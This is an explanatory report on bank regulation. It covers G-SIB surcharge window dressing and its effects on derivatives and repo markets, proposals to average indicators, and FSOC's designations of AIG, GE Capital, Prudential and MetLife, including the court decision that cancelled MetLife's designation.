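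The biggest uncertainty is whether banks outside Europe also shrank in December, because Garcia and colleagues had no quarterly data for them. If those banks did shrink, European banks' shares of the sample totals fell by less than it seemed. Even when the researchers assumed an extreme 15% drop in the sample totals in the last quarter, they found 11 banks that had benefited. But that comparison used estimated scores for September and March and official scores for December. When they used estimates for all three dates, they found nine banks under their normal assumptions and five under the extreme one. This is good evidence that some banks escaped higher requirements, but the exact number is much less certain.

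Comparing score reductions in basis points exaggerates the difference between G-SIBs and smaller banks. G-SIBs in this sample had an average score of 274, compared with 16 for the others, so the same percentage cut would take about 17 times as many points off the average G-SIB's score. *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) found that G-SIBs and other large banks in the banking union shrank by similar amounts relative to their scores.

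### Is the surcharge the cause?

Banks have many reasons besides their G-SIB scores to look smaller on 31 December. Some countries tax bank balance sheets, and contributions to deposit insurance and resolution funds can depend on year-end figures. A bank's leverage ratio also improves when it has fewer assets. Customers may need less from banks over the holidays, or may be adjusting their own year-end accounts. American banks were already shrinking their balance sheets around reporting dates in the 1970s, long before the G-SIB list existed.

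The best attempt to separate these causes is *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a working paper for the Basel Committee. It uses confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. Together, these banks held about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The paper compares 15 banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a bucket boundary with 55 that were above a boundary or far from one, before and after the surcharges began to take effect in 2016.

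Before 2016, banks just below a surcharge boundary and those in the comparison group both reported year-end derivatives about 5% below the neighbouring quarters. Afterwards, the year-end drop grew to more than 20% in 2019 for banks just below a boundary, but barely changed for the comparison group. The surcharges added 8 percentage points to the year-end cuts of banks just below a boundary, after controlling for size, business model, capital and country. Naylor and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about €30 trillion of derivatives a year, or around half of the total year-end drop.

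Taxes and holidays can't easily explain this result, because they would have to affect banks just below a boundary more than other banks, starting in 2016. The other group's year-end cuts did not get smaller, so there is no sign that competitors took over the business.

As printed, the main measure adds together the fall from September and the rise by March, so a bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 counts as having cut by 20%. Three alternative measures without this double counting gave effects of 6 to 8 percentage points, so the finding holds up, but €20 trillion to €30 trillion is a safer estimate. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a later summary by the same researchers, gave a range of 3% to 5% of the global market.

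The result also depends on which banks count as close to a boundary. When Naylor and colleagues included all banks within 25 points of one, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. When they included banks from 20 points below to 15 points above, it vanished. Yet a bank slightly above a boundary seems to have just as much to gain from dropping below it. The researchers suggest that such banks expect supervisors to use their judgement to move them back up. That may be true, but supervisors rarely override the formula.

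A simpler explanation is that the scores used to sort the banks already reflected their December cuts, so banks that shrank enough ended up below a boundary and the rest ended up above it. This would make the comparison harder to interpret, but it would not make the surcharge irrelevant, because a bank that was shrinking only for tax reasons would have no reason to finish just below a bucket boundary.

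Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in a paper for Germany's central bank, also found the strongest effects near bucket boundaries and at banks with high surcharges. In their global sample, G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs with low capital ratios made much larger cuts than other G-SIBs. Those banks had the most to gain from a lower surcharge, but also from improving the ratios themselves.

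The Financial Services Forum, the banks' trade group, disagrees. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, its paper, plots the change in scores between the third and fourth quarters for 37 American banks from 2018 to 2023. Eight were G-SIBs, and the other 29 were so far below the threshold that they had no reason to manage their scores. In both groups, some scores rose and others fell. The Forum concludes that there is no "smoking gun" and that tax planning, accounting or the renewal of customer contracts could explain the falls.

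The paper is right that a fall in scores in December doesn't prove a motive. But its chart mixes G-SIBs near a boundary with those that had nothing to gain from a lower score, and it doesn't check whether scores recovered in the new year. In a study of American banks summarised by Garcia and colleagues, Berry, Khan and Rezende found that G-SIBs cut their derivatives more than other banks did at year-end, and that this gap had widened since the surcharges began.

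Banks regularly cancel derivatives contracts that offset one another, which reduces the total face value without changing the risk much. If they do this in December and new contracts build up over the following months, the figures will look like window dressing even if the banks weren't trying to lower their scores.

### What happens to the repo market

Banks can shrink their repurchase agreements, or repos, especially quickly. In a repo, one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a set price, usually the next day, so in effect it borrows cash with the security as collateral. Investment funds use repos to earn interest on spare cash, and other investors use them to finance bond holdings.

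Repos outstanding at 22 large banks in the banking union have dropped by as much as 25%, or €325 billion, at year-end, according to Torstensson and Welz. Banks start pulling back six or seven days before the end of the year and take more than ten days to return to normal. Because fewer banks are willing to take in cash and hand over bonds, investors have to accept less interest, and the average repo rate falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. A fund that lends €1 billion for a week at a rate 2 points lower earns about €390,000 less.

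The larger danger is that something else goes wrong in the same week. For example, a fund that suddenly needs cash to meet withdrawals might find its usual banks are not lending and have to sell bonds instead. The rule would then have made the financial system more fragile for a few days each year.

The evidence that the G-SIB surcharge causes the year-end drop is weaker for repos than for derivatives. European banks also cut repos by about 12.5% at the end of other quarters, when doing so can improve their leverage ratio but not their G-SIB score. This suggests the surcharge explains at most about half of the year-end drop. Naylor and colleagues found only weak evidence of an effect on repos, and none that was statistically significant among the largest banks.

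Quarterly figures may be too coarse for the repo market, where most loans last a day. Naylor and colleagues describe a study by Bassi and others that used individual transactions. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs near a bucket boundary cut the repos that would appear on their year-end balance sheets, but not those that would not. G-SIBs further from a boundary cut neither kind. This comparison is a clever test of motive, but the study covered only six banks.

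### Averaging the indicators

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing*. The committee asked whether banks should average quarter-end, month-end or daily figures and said it preferred daily ones, Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports.

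The table shows how much the choice affects what the invented bank would report if it scored 237 for most of the year but dropped to 222 for two weeks around 31 December.

| Basis for the score | Reported score | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end | 222 | 1 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 233 | 2 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 236 | 2 |
| Daily average | 236 | 2 |

A single dip of this size would not work under any kind of averaging. But if the bank made the same cuts at the end of every quarter, its quarter-end average would still be 222. On the earlier assumptions, four dips would cost it about €15 million in lost lending margin, far less than the €210 million it would save. With daily averaging, the bank could lower its score only by doing less business for much of the year.

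There is good evidence that averaging changes banks' behaviour. European banks can calculate their leverage ratios from quarter-end positions, while banks in some other places must use daily averages. Research cited by Naylor and colleagues found that European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end much more than the others did. Earlier work summarised by Garcia and colleagues found that much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared after American regulators made greater use of quarterly averages in the 1980s.

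The main objection is that banks would have to collect and check far more data, and supervisors would have to review it. Torstensson and Welz think the benefits are likely to outweigh this burden, and suggest using daily averages only for the items that banks can change most easily. They advise against limiting the requirement to G-SIBs, because that would give banks just below the threshold another reason to stay there. Supervisors could not solve the problem by correcting individual scores, because moving one bank to a higher bucket would leave the world totals too low and every other bank's score wrong.

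The IIF, a global association of financial firms, responded to the consultation jointly with two other industry groups (IIF, 2024). They asked for the new method to be an international minimum standard, and for countries to wait for the Committee to finish before settling their own approaches. The Federal Reserve's proposed reform also includes averaging.

*Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* explains that averaging might calm the repo market in December but reduce the amount of business banks are willing to do overall. A bank that has kept its surcharge down by shrinking for two weeks would have to choose between shrinking all year and holding more capital. The surcharge was supposed to present banks with that choice, so the loss of capacity is not a good argument for letting them avoid it.

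The Committee's October 2026 announcement included final rules against window dressing. The assessment behind the 2025 list still used year-end figures, although for the end-2022 assessment the Committee had also collected quarter-end averages of the ten indicators it considered most vulnerable to window dressing.

### Where the business goes

*GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) used the Federal Reserve's confidential records of corporate loans and found that American G-SIBs facing higher surcharges lent less to companies than other large banks did. The companies borrowed more from those other banks, and their total borrowing hardly changed.

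The surcharge moves lending from banks whose failure would do the most harm to banks whose failure would do less. That is roughly its purpose, and it eases concern about the cost to the economy. The shift is more worrying for small companies, because a business with one lender may have to start again with a bank that knows nothing about it. Companies that already borrow from several banks can switch most easily.

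Business can also move to firms outside the banking system. JPMorgan's unwanted depositors, for example, could put their cash in money market funds. Lending can move too. A G-SIB with a 2% surcharge needs €200 million of extra capital to lend companies €10 billion at a 100% risk weight. A private credit fund, which raises money from investors to lend to companies, has no such requirement. The bank may lend to the fund instead, with the fund's investors taking the first losses.

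When a bank moves loans to a fund, the effect on its score depends on how the rules classify the fund. A hypothetical bank gets about 0.18 points for €10 billion of domestic company loans, because they count only towards size. If a fund takes over the loans and borrows €6 billion from the bank to pay for them, the bank gets about 0.11 points when the fund doesn't count as a financial institution, but 0.46 when it does. The higher score makes more sense if the concern is how losses spread between financial firms.

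The surcharge may have contributed to the rapid growth in American G-SIBs' lending to nonbank financial firms, which Better Markets raised in its objections to the Federal Reserve's reform. But ordinary capital requirements also favour lending to these firms over making the loans directly, and investors have been keen to put money into private credit, so the growth alone can't show how much business the surcharge has pushed out of the banks. With more of the loans made by nonbanks, a list of banks covers less of the risk than it would if the banks still made the loans themselves.

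## How did the United States designate AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife?

Between July 2013 and December 2014, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) placed four companies under Federal Reserve supervision. Three were mainly insurers, and the fourth was the finance arm of General Electric. All four had left that supervision by the end of 2018.

| Company | Designated | Vote | Main concern | How it left |
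|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 8 July 2013 | Unanimous | Customer withdrawals forcing asset sales | FSOC vote, September 2017 |
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | 9–0 | Reliance on short-term borrowing | FSOC vote, June 2016 |
| Prudential | 19 September 2013 | 7–2 | Counterparties' losses and forced asset sales | FSOC vote, October 2018 |
| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 9–1 | Counterparties' losses and forced asset sales | Court ruling, March 2016 |

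### What section 113 requires

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate a company because its financial distress could do harm, or because its activities could, even if the company is healthy. FSOC relied on financial distress in all four cases, so it had to show what would happen if the company got into trouble, but did not have to show which of its activities were dangerous.

FSOC can designate a company only if financial activities account for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. That helps explain why it designated GE Capital and not its parent, which also made jet engines and turbines.

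Designation requires a two-thirds majority, which is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled, and the Treasury Secretary must vote in favor. FSOC first votes on a proposed designation and sends the company its reasons. The company can then ask for a hearing, after which FSOC has 60 days to decide, according to American Banker's *MetLife Gets Chance to Protest FSOC Designation*. ThinkAdvisor's *Prudential loses appeal, is designated a SIFI by FSOC* (2013) reported that a designated company has 30 days to sue in federal court.

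FSOC must also review every designation at least once a year. Releasing a company takes the same two-thirds majority, including the Treasury Secretary. Four of the ten members can therefore block a designation or keep one in place, even if the other six disagree.

### The 2012 guidance

In April 2012, FSOC adopted guidance that put numbers to some of the law's ten factors and divided its evaluations into three stages. In the first, it looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met at least one of these thresholds:

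| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Credit default swaps that other parties have written on the company's debt | $30 billion |
| Derivatives liabilities | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Assets divided by equity | 15 |
| Debt due within a year, as a share of assets | 10% |

The two ratios leave out an insurer's separate accounts, which hold customers' investments apart from the insurer's own. Without those accounts, MetLife's assets were only about eight times its equity. But a company had to meet just one of the five thresholds, and a very large company can easily reach those set in dollars. AIG, for example, had $48.5 billion of debt.

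In the second stage, FSOC studied the remaining companies using information from public sources and other regulators. In the third, it contacted a company and asked it for confidential data. MetLife's third stage and hearing took 17 months. FSOC members' staff met with the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it, according to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination Regarding MetLife, Inc* (2014).

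The guidance defined material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default. FSOC assumed that the distress would happen when the financial industry and the economy were already weak, and asked whether the harm to markets and lending could "inflict significant damage on the broader economy". It looked for three ways the harm might spread: losses for the company's lenders, customers and trading partners (exposure), forced sales (asset liquidation) and the loss of a critical function or service.

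### AIG and GE Capital

AIG told FSOC that it would not contest its designation. It had shrunk a lot since its rescue in 2008, but it was still the third-largest insurer in the United States, with more than 18 million life insurance and retirement customers. FSOC's *Basis of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013) argues that many of these customers could withdraw their savings early. AIG's life insurance business held far less in easily sold assets than customers could withdraw, so AIG, which held about $152 billion of corporate debt, might have had to sell some of its bonds quickly.

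FSOC was also concerned about other firms' exposure to AIG, which had about $215 billion of derivatives by face value, many of them with large global banks. It conceded that each firm's exposure might be small, but argued that the combined exposures could destabilise markets.

AIG was also the only one of the three insurers for which FSOC gave much weight to the risk that its failure would cut off a critical service. AIG insured 98% of the Fortune 500, and competitors might have struggled to replace some of its specialised policies quickly.

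The Federal Reserve already supervised AIG because AIG owned a savings bank. But this supervision did not subject AIG to the stricter standards of section 165, and AIG could have ended it by giving up its status as a savings and loan holding company. MetLife had similarly stopped being a bank holding company in early 2013.

GE Capital was a lender with roughly $540 billion in assets. It financed equipment, companies and consumers, but had no large base of insured deposits to fund this business. A&O Shearman's *US FSOC Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital as SIFI* lists its reliance on short-term wholesale funding and its leading position in several funding markets among FSOC's concerns. GE Capital raised much of its short-term funding by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt. If investors had refused to renew it, GE Capital would have had to sell assets or cut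 lending, and money market funds that held the paper could have suffered losses. GE Capital was the most bank-like of the four companies, and no FSOC member voted against its designation.

### Prudential and MetLife

Prudential had about $710 billion in assets when FSOC designated it. FSOC found that the direct exposures of Prudential's counterparties were small compared with their capital, but argued that together, across many markets, these exposures could add to the losses of large, heavily indebted financial firms. It also feared that customers would cash in life insurance and annuities (contracts that pay a regular income) and force Prudential to sell bonds. Prudential contested the designation at a hearing and lost. American Banker's *Prudential Drops Attempt to Overturn Systemic Designation* reported that the company decided not to sue.

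MetLife was larger, with $909 billion in assets. The figures in FSOC's published explanation show where a sudden demand for cash might have come from.

| Source of demand | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investors refusing to renew notes and commercial paper backed by MetLife | $35 billion |
| Borrowers of MetLife's securities returning them and taking back their cash collateral | $30 billion |
| Customers withdrawing money from policies with little or no penalty | $49 billion |
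| Total | $114 billion |

The total is slightly more than MetLife's entire $108 billion holding of American corporate securities, which equalled over four days of average trading in that market. If MetLife had sold at a rate of a tenth of average daily trading, selling the whole holding would have taken more than 40 trading days.

The $114 billion total overstates how much cash MetLife would have needed immediately. The notes fell due at different times, and anyone who reclaimed collateral had to return MetLife's securities. About $8 billion of the collateral was repayable within one business day, but most of the securities MetLife would have received in return were government and agency bonds, which are easy to sell. However, the total leaves out money that customers might have paid a penalty to withdraw. FSOC's public explanation does not estimate how much MetLife would have had to sell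 or how far prices would have fallen.

FSOC's most specific example of contagion involved money market funds. At the start of 2013, these funds held more than half of the commercial paper backed by MetLife. FSOC calculated that a default could push as many as 65 funds below their promised value of one dollar a share, as Lehman's bankruptcy had done to one fund in 2008.

The *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014) record that MetLife lost its hearing and the final vote, in which only FSOC's insurance expert voted against designation. MetLife then sued.

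### Would policyholders run?

FSOC's members disagreed most over Prudential. Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Roy Woodall, FSOC's independent insurance expert, voted against designating it. John Huff, Missouri's insurance regulator and a non-voting member, agreed with them. FSOC published all three opinions with its *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013).

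Woodall accepted that customers had run on life insurers before, but said they had never done so on the scale or at the speed FSOC imagined. He objected that FSOC had assumed every Prudential insurance subsidiary would fail at once while millions of customers withdrew their money. Huff argued that people buy life insurance for protection and do not treat it like a bank account. They may also face penalties and tax if they cash in a policy.

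Suppose a customer has an insurance policy with a cash value of $80,000, including $30,000 of investment gains. With a 5% penalty on the cash value and a 20% tax on the gains, cashing it in would cost $10,000, and the customer's family would lose the death benefit. A customer in poor health might be unable to buy another policy.

State guaranty associations give this customer another reason to stay. They collect money from other insurers to protect the customers of a failed one. In 2014, 41 states covered up to $100,000 of a life policy's cash value. A customer with $500,000 in a policy would have much more to fear, since $400,000 would be above the limit.

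The dissenters also thought FSOC underrated the state regulators, who could take over a weak insurer and temporarily stop withdrawals. DeMarco and Woodall added that if the guaranty system was too weak, that was an industry-wide problem that designating one company would not solve.

FSOC gave its fullest reply in its explanation for designating MetLife. It acknowledged that MetLife could delay many withdrawals for up to six months and that regulators could impose their own freeze. But it argued that a freeze might alarm MetLife's other creditors and customers of other insurers, and that customers who expected a freeze might rush to withdraw before it began. It added that state regulators had direct authority over MetLife's American insurance subsidiaries but generally not over the parent company, and that their powers had never been tested on an insurer so large.

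The guaranty associations could collect at most $2.9 billion a year for life insurance and $3.4 billion for annuities nationwide. If MetLife's American insurers had failed with assets 5% short of their $308 billion in general liabilities, the gap would have been about $15 billion, or almost two and a half years of the associations' combined capacity. That would have been a serious strain, but insurers normally pay claims over decades, so the associations would not have needed all the money immediately.

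FSOC's case that customers might run was weaker for ordinary policyholders than for professional investors, who have no death benefit to lose and can leave by declining to renew a loan. AIG's troubles in 2008 came partly from securities borrowers demanding their cash back, not just from its credit default swaps. MetLife's similar securities lending programme was therefore a more convincing danger than a run by millions of households.

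The dissenters also objected to how FSOC added up exposures. DeMarco noted that no large financial institution had more than a very small share of its equity at risk from Prudential. Woodall warned that if many small exposures could add up to a systemic threat, FSOC could designate any company above a certain size, even though FSOC had said that size alone was not enough.

FSOC answered that creditors may not know which firms have suffered losses, so they pull back from many at once. This happened in 2008, but it does not show how large a company's failure must be to have this effect. FSOC also stressed that the law requires only that a company's distress "could" pose a threat, so FSOC did not have to show that the damage was likely.

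ThinkAdvisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, FSOC Is Now in Retreat* (2018) reported complaints that the process was opaque and inconsistent, since FSOC had named three insurers but not Berkshire Hathaway or BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

### What Federal Reserve supervision involved

A designated company had to accept supervision of the whole group and prepare a resolution plan, but the Federal Reserve never finished the other standards that section 165 required.

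GE Capital was the only one of the four to receive a full set of extra requirements. The Federal Reserve's order, published in the Federal Register (2015), covered capital, liquidity, capital planning, stress tests and transactions with the rest of General Electric. By then, two years after the designation, GE Capital was already selling much of its business, so the Federal Reserve applied the main capital and liquidity rules from January 2016 and postponed most of the rest until 2018. GE Capital was released from its designation before 2018, so the postponed requirements never took effect.

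Rules written for banks were harder to apply to insurers. Woodall had warned that the Dodd-Frank Act might force the Federal Reserve to apply bank capital minimums to Prudential. Congress removed that risk in December 2014, and in June 2016 the Federal Reserve proposed risk-management and liquidity standards for designated insurers and asked for comments on how to set their capital requirements. It finished neither set of rules before the last insurer's designation ended. AIG was designated for more than four years and Prudential for five without being subject to the special capital standards that designation was supposed to bring.

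Supervision still added $135 million a year to Prudential's compliance spending, by the company's own estimate, according to *The Last SIFI*, an essay by Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer. That was less than 0.02% of Prudential's assets, but the company also had to take into account capital rules that the Federal Reserve might still write.

### How GE Capital and AIG left

GE Capital asked FSOC to rescind its designation in March 2016. Since being designated, it had sold about $272 billion of assets, more than half of its total, and cut its short-term funding by 86%, according to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital*. FSOC rescinded the designation that June without a dissenting vote. Designation had given General Electric a reason to shrink its finance arm, though the company also wanted to concentrate on its industrial businesses.

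The vote on AIG was much closer. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that FSOC voted six to three for release on 29 September 2017. Jay Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had recused himself. Six votes was exactly two-thirds of the nine cast, but would have fallen short of two-thirds of all ten voting members.

The earlier appointees split over AIG's release. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve and had voted to designate MetLife in 2014, supported it. Three other members who had voted to designate MetLife opposed it.

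FSOC said that changes since 2013 had altered its conclusions about AIG. Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, objected that the $500 billion company was not fundamentally different from the one FSOC had designated. AIG had done most of its shrinking before the designation, and Kress puts the reduction since then at roughly 10%.

One piece of FSOC's evidence supports Gelzinis's argument. FSOC cited a fall in AIG's SRISK, a market-based estimate of how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in share prices. But AIG's SRISK was already close to zero in 2013, which suggests that FSOC should not have designated AIG, rather than that AIG later became safer.

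### Prudential's release

FSOC kept Prudential's designation after its reviews in 2014 and 2015. In 2015 it said that it would generally release a company that had addressed the key factors behind its designation. FSOC released Prudential in October 2018, although the company had grown since it was designated. Kress reports that its total assets had risen by 17%, its repos by 45%, its securities lending by 13% and its derivatives by 37%.

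FSOC's *Notice and Explanation* (2018) gives two main reasons for releasing Prudential from designation. FSOC now expected fewer customers to withdraw, and therefore saw no significant risk that Prudential's asset sales would disrupt markets. It also gave weight to a 2014 New Jersey law that let the state's insurance regulator supervise the whole group.

Kress calls the release unlawful and makes three objections. The first is that FSOC was supposed to focus, under its own procedures, on material changes in the company or its markets, but it simply reconsidered the withdrawal estimates from 2013.

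Kress also criticises the new estimates. FSOC looked at withdrawals from AIG in 2008, but the government's $85 billion loan had reassured AIG's customers. It also looked at insurers that failed in the early 1990s, but they were small and failed when markets were calm. It used a liquidity model from A.M. Best, a credit rating agency, without knowing what data supported the model's assumptions. And it dismissed Prudential's SRISK, the third-highest among American financial companies, a year after citing the same measure in AIG's favour.

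The third objection concerns the New Jersey law, which lets the state monitor the group. Kress doubts that the law clearly allows the state to set capital and liquidity rules for the parent company. The Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to consider how far other agencies already regulate a company, but Kress thinks FSOC looked only at supervision.

FSOC reported that Prudential had lower leverage and more assets it could sell easily, and that a shock to the company would disturb markets less, relative to other large institutions, than in 2012. It ranked Prudential 11th among large financial institutions for the effect of a fall in the value of its assets. These changes are material, and they matter more to a forced sale than total size does. Kress therefore overstates the case in claiming that FSOC did not even try to show that Prudential had become less of a threat.

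But the new withdrawal estimates were central to the decision, and Kress is right that the evidence for them was thin. Woodall and Huff were right to ask for realistic scenarios in 2013, yet FSOC based the new estimates on cases in which the government had stepped in or the insurers were much smaller. Neither the designation nor the release rested on good evidence of how customers would behave if a giant insurer were failing without government help.

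Nobody challenged the release in court. Kress notes that a competitor might have had the right to sue but would have gained too little to justify the cost. A designated company has far more at stake, as MetLife's lawsuit showed.

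## Why did a court strike down MetLife's designation?

On 30 March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled MetLife's designation. Collyer (2016) gave three reasons in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. FSOC had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, then dropped that step without admitting it. It had assumed that MetLife's distress would badly damage the economy without estimating anyone's losses. And it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

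Collyer did not decide whether MetLife's failure would endanger the economy. She ruled on how FSOC had reached and explained its decision.

### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

Under section 113, a judge may decide only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard American test for agency decisions that favours the agency. The judge may not substitute her own view of the risk for the agency's. She checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally, and she can rely only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, not on reasons its lawyers offer later.

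An agency must also follow its own published approach or explain why it has not. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

Suppose a city promises to inspect a restaurant's kitchen before refusing it a licence. If the city refuses without inspecting and denies it ever made the promise, a judge can cancel the refusal without deciding whether the kitchen was clean. The city can then inspect the kitchen and refuse again.

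Under Section 113, the judge can only dismiss the company's lawsuit or rescind the designation. In many other cases, a court can leave an agency's decision in force while the agency writes a better explanation. The gaps in FSOC's explanation therefore ended MetLife's designation, although FSOC could have started the process again.

### The argument MetLife lost

MetLife first argued it was not eligible for designation because it fell short of the 85% threshold for financial activities. More than 25% of its revenue and 30% of its assets were abroad. The law's definition of financial activities refers to insuring people "in any State" and to investments that comply with state law, so MetLife claimed its foreign business did not count toward the threshold.

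Collyer rejected this argument. MetLife had abandoned one version of it and had never put the others to FSOC. She added that the others would have failed anyway, partly because a company's assets need only be "related to" financial activities. MetLife had also taken a different view in 2000, when it listed subsidiaries in Uruguay and Indonesia as financial while seeking to register with the Federal Reserve as a financial holding company.

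If MetLife had won on this point, FSOC could not have designated any insurer with enough business abroad, no matter how much damage the insurer's failure might do in the United States.

### The missing vulnerability assessment

Collyer's first reason for rescinding the designation can be set out in four steps:

1. In its 2012 guidance, FSOC sorted the law's ten factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability would show how much a company's distress could hurt the economy. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation would show how vulnerable the company was to distress.
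2. When FSOC designated MetLife, it assumed the distress and used all six categories to assess the effects.
3. An agency that departs from its published approach must acknowledge the change and explain it.
4. FSOC denied that it had changed anything, so its decision was arbitrary and capricious.

The government appealed. *Brief for Appellant* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) argued that assessing a company's vulnerability is different from estimating how likely it is to fail. FSOC had examined all three vulnerability categories and found that MetLife's total leverage was higher than that of all but one of its peers. Leverage also matters once a company is in trouble, because a heavily indebted company uses up its capital faster and has to sell more assets. The government added that FSOC had not estimated the likelihood of distress in its three earlier designations either, and that MetLife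 had read the public explanations of them.

In *Brief for Appellee*, MetLife's lawyers, Sur, Scalia and colleagues (2016), replied that this reading gave both groups of categories the same function. They also argued that FSOC had told state regulators it would assess MetLife's vulnerability, and that it had not acknowledged a change merely by skipping the step three times before.

MetLife has the better argument here. FSOC had written that highly indebted, illiquid and lightly regulated companies were "more likely to be more vulnerable" to distress, which is about how likely they are to get into trouble. But the guidance did not require a numerical probability. FSOC could probably have met its own standard with a few pages comparing MetLife's vulnerability with that of other insurers, using evidence it already had. It could also have changed the guidance openly. Instead, its lawyer told Collyer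 at the hearing that FSOC's position had been consistent, while also arguing that FSOC had explained any change.

### Does the law require an estimate of likelihood?

Collyer did not rule on whether the Dodd-Frank Act itself requires an estimate. If it does, FSOC could not remove the requirement by rewriting its guidance.

Suppose each of two insurers would cost the economy $500 billion if it failed. One has a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year, and the other a 1 in 5,000 chance. The expected harm is $10 billion a year from the first and $0.1 billion from the second. The test in Section 113 is whether a company's distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability, and on a plain reading the result is the same for both insurers.

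Another section of the law supports that reading, because it tells FSOC to require supervision of companies that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress or failure. The government also pointed to testimony Congress heard before passing the law. Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said AIG had failed to protect itself against a very unlikely event. A test based on likelihood might therefore have missed AIG, the company that did most to inspire the law.

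MetLife answered that three of the listed factors (leverage, short-term funding and existing regulation) directly affect a company's chance of getting into trouble. It also argued that extra rules for a company with no plausible risk of distress would impose a burden without a benefit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, went further and argued that section 113 requires a vulnerability analysis before a company can be designated.

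The listed factors fit either reading, though. Leverage makes a company more likely to fail and increases its creditors' losses if it does. The words "could" and "in the event of" favor the government's reading. The likelihood of failure matters when deciding whether a designation is worthwhile, but Congress was free to have FSOC consider only the damage a failure would cause, which is what the Basel Committee's score measures for banks.

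### Exposures and losses

The second ground concerns how FSOC measured the damage:

1. Under the guidance, a company threatens financial stability only if the disruption would be severe enough to "inflict significant damage on the broader economy". For harm that spreads through counterparties, their exposures must be large enough to materially impair them.
2. FSOC added up the exposures and repeatedly wrote that the firms concerned "could" suffer losses, without estimating how much they would lose.
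3. A total of exposures does not show whether the losses would be severe.
4. FSOC had therefore replaced its published standard with a weaker one, again without saying so.

Suppose a bank lends MetLife $100 million and holds bonds worth $102 million as collateral. MetLife defaults, and the bank sells the bonds in a falling market for $97 million. The bank's exposure was $100 million, but it loses only $3 million.

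FSOC answered that collateral reduced the danger to counterparties only by increasing the danger from forced sales. Collyer replied that FSOC should then have counted the danger under forced sales, instead of in full under both. The government responded that some creditors might suffer losses while others sold collateral. That is plausible, but the same loan cannot cause its full damage through both creditor losses and forced sales.

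FSOC put the exposures from MetLife's dealings in capital markets at $183 billion, while MetLife put them at $90 billion. MetLife presented evidence that no global systemically important bank or insurer would lose more than 2% of its equity if MetLife became insolvent.

In its appeal, the government argued that even $90 billion was a lot of money, about half a percent of American GDP. But it first described the $90 billion as MetLife's estimate of exposures, then began calling it "direct losses" on the same page. Collyer had objected to this same confusion between exposures and losses.

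The government had a stronger argument that direct losses understate the harm from a panic. It also noted that the largest American insurers to have failed had assets of less than $15 billion, so their creditors' recoveries were a poor guide to what MetLife's would recover.

FSOC's full decision also included a simulation of forced sales in which MetLife sold its assets in random order. MetLife's consultants instead assumed that it would start with the assets that were easiest to sell, and found that it could meet even extreme demands for cash without seriously disrupting markets. A real company would probably try to do that, although some of MetLife's safest securities also supported its reserves and might not have been free to sell. Collyer did not discuss the simulation, so her criticism is more convincing for exposures than for forced sales.

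She also faulted FSOC for not projecting which institutions would have to react and how markets would destabilise. Nobody could forecast that reliably, but FSOC could have estimated a range of losses under a stated scenario, such as a 10% or 20% fall in the value of the collateral. The Federal Reserve already ran similar tests on large banks each year.

FSOC might also have used a different legal test. Collyer noted that an analysis of how closely MetLife was tied to other firms would suit section 113's alternative test, which is based on the nature and scale of a company's activities. Woodall had suggested that test in his dissent.

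### The cost to MetLife

Collyer based the third ground on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided nine months earlier. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate certain emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA estimated that regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year but treated the cost as irrelevant to whether to regulate. The Court ruled against the EPA, reasoning that no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good.

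Collyer applied this reasoning to MetLife:

1. An agency that must decide what is "appropriate" has to consider cost, if cost is relevant to the decision.
2. Section 113 tells FSOC to consider "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate".
3. Cost is related to risk, because billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more likely to get into trouble.
4. FSOC refused to consider cost at all, so its decision was arbitrary and capricious.

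The second and third steps are the weak ones. The Clean Air Act provision did not specify which considerations made regulation appropriate, but section 113 lists ten factors and limits any others to those related to risk. The word "deems" also seems to leave the choice to FSOC. The government pointed out that in other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress had expressly required regulators to weigh costs.

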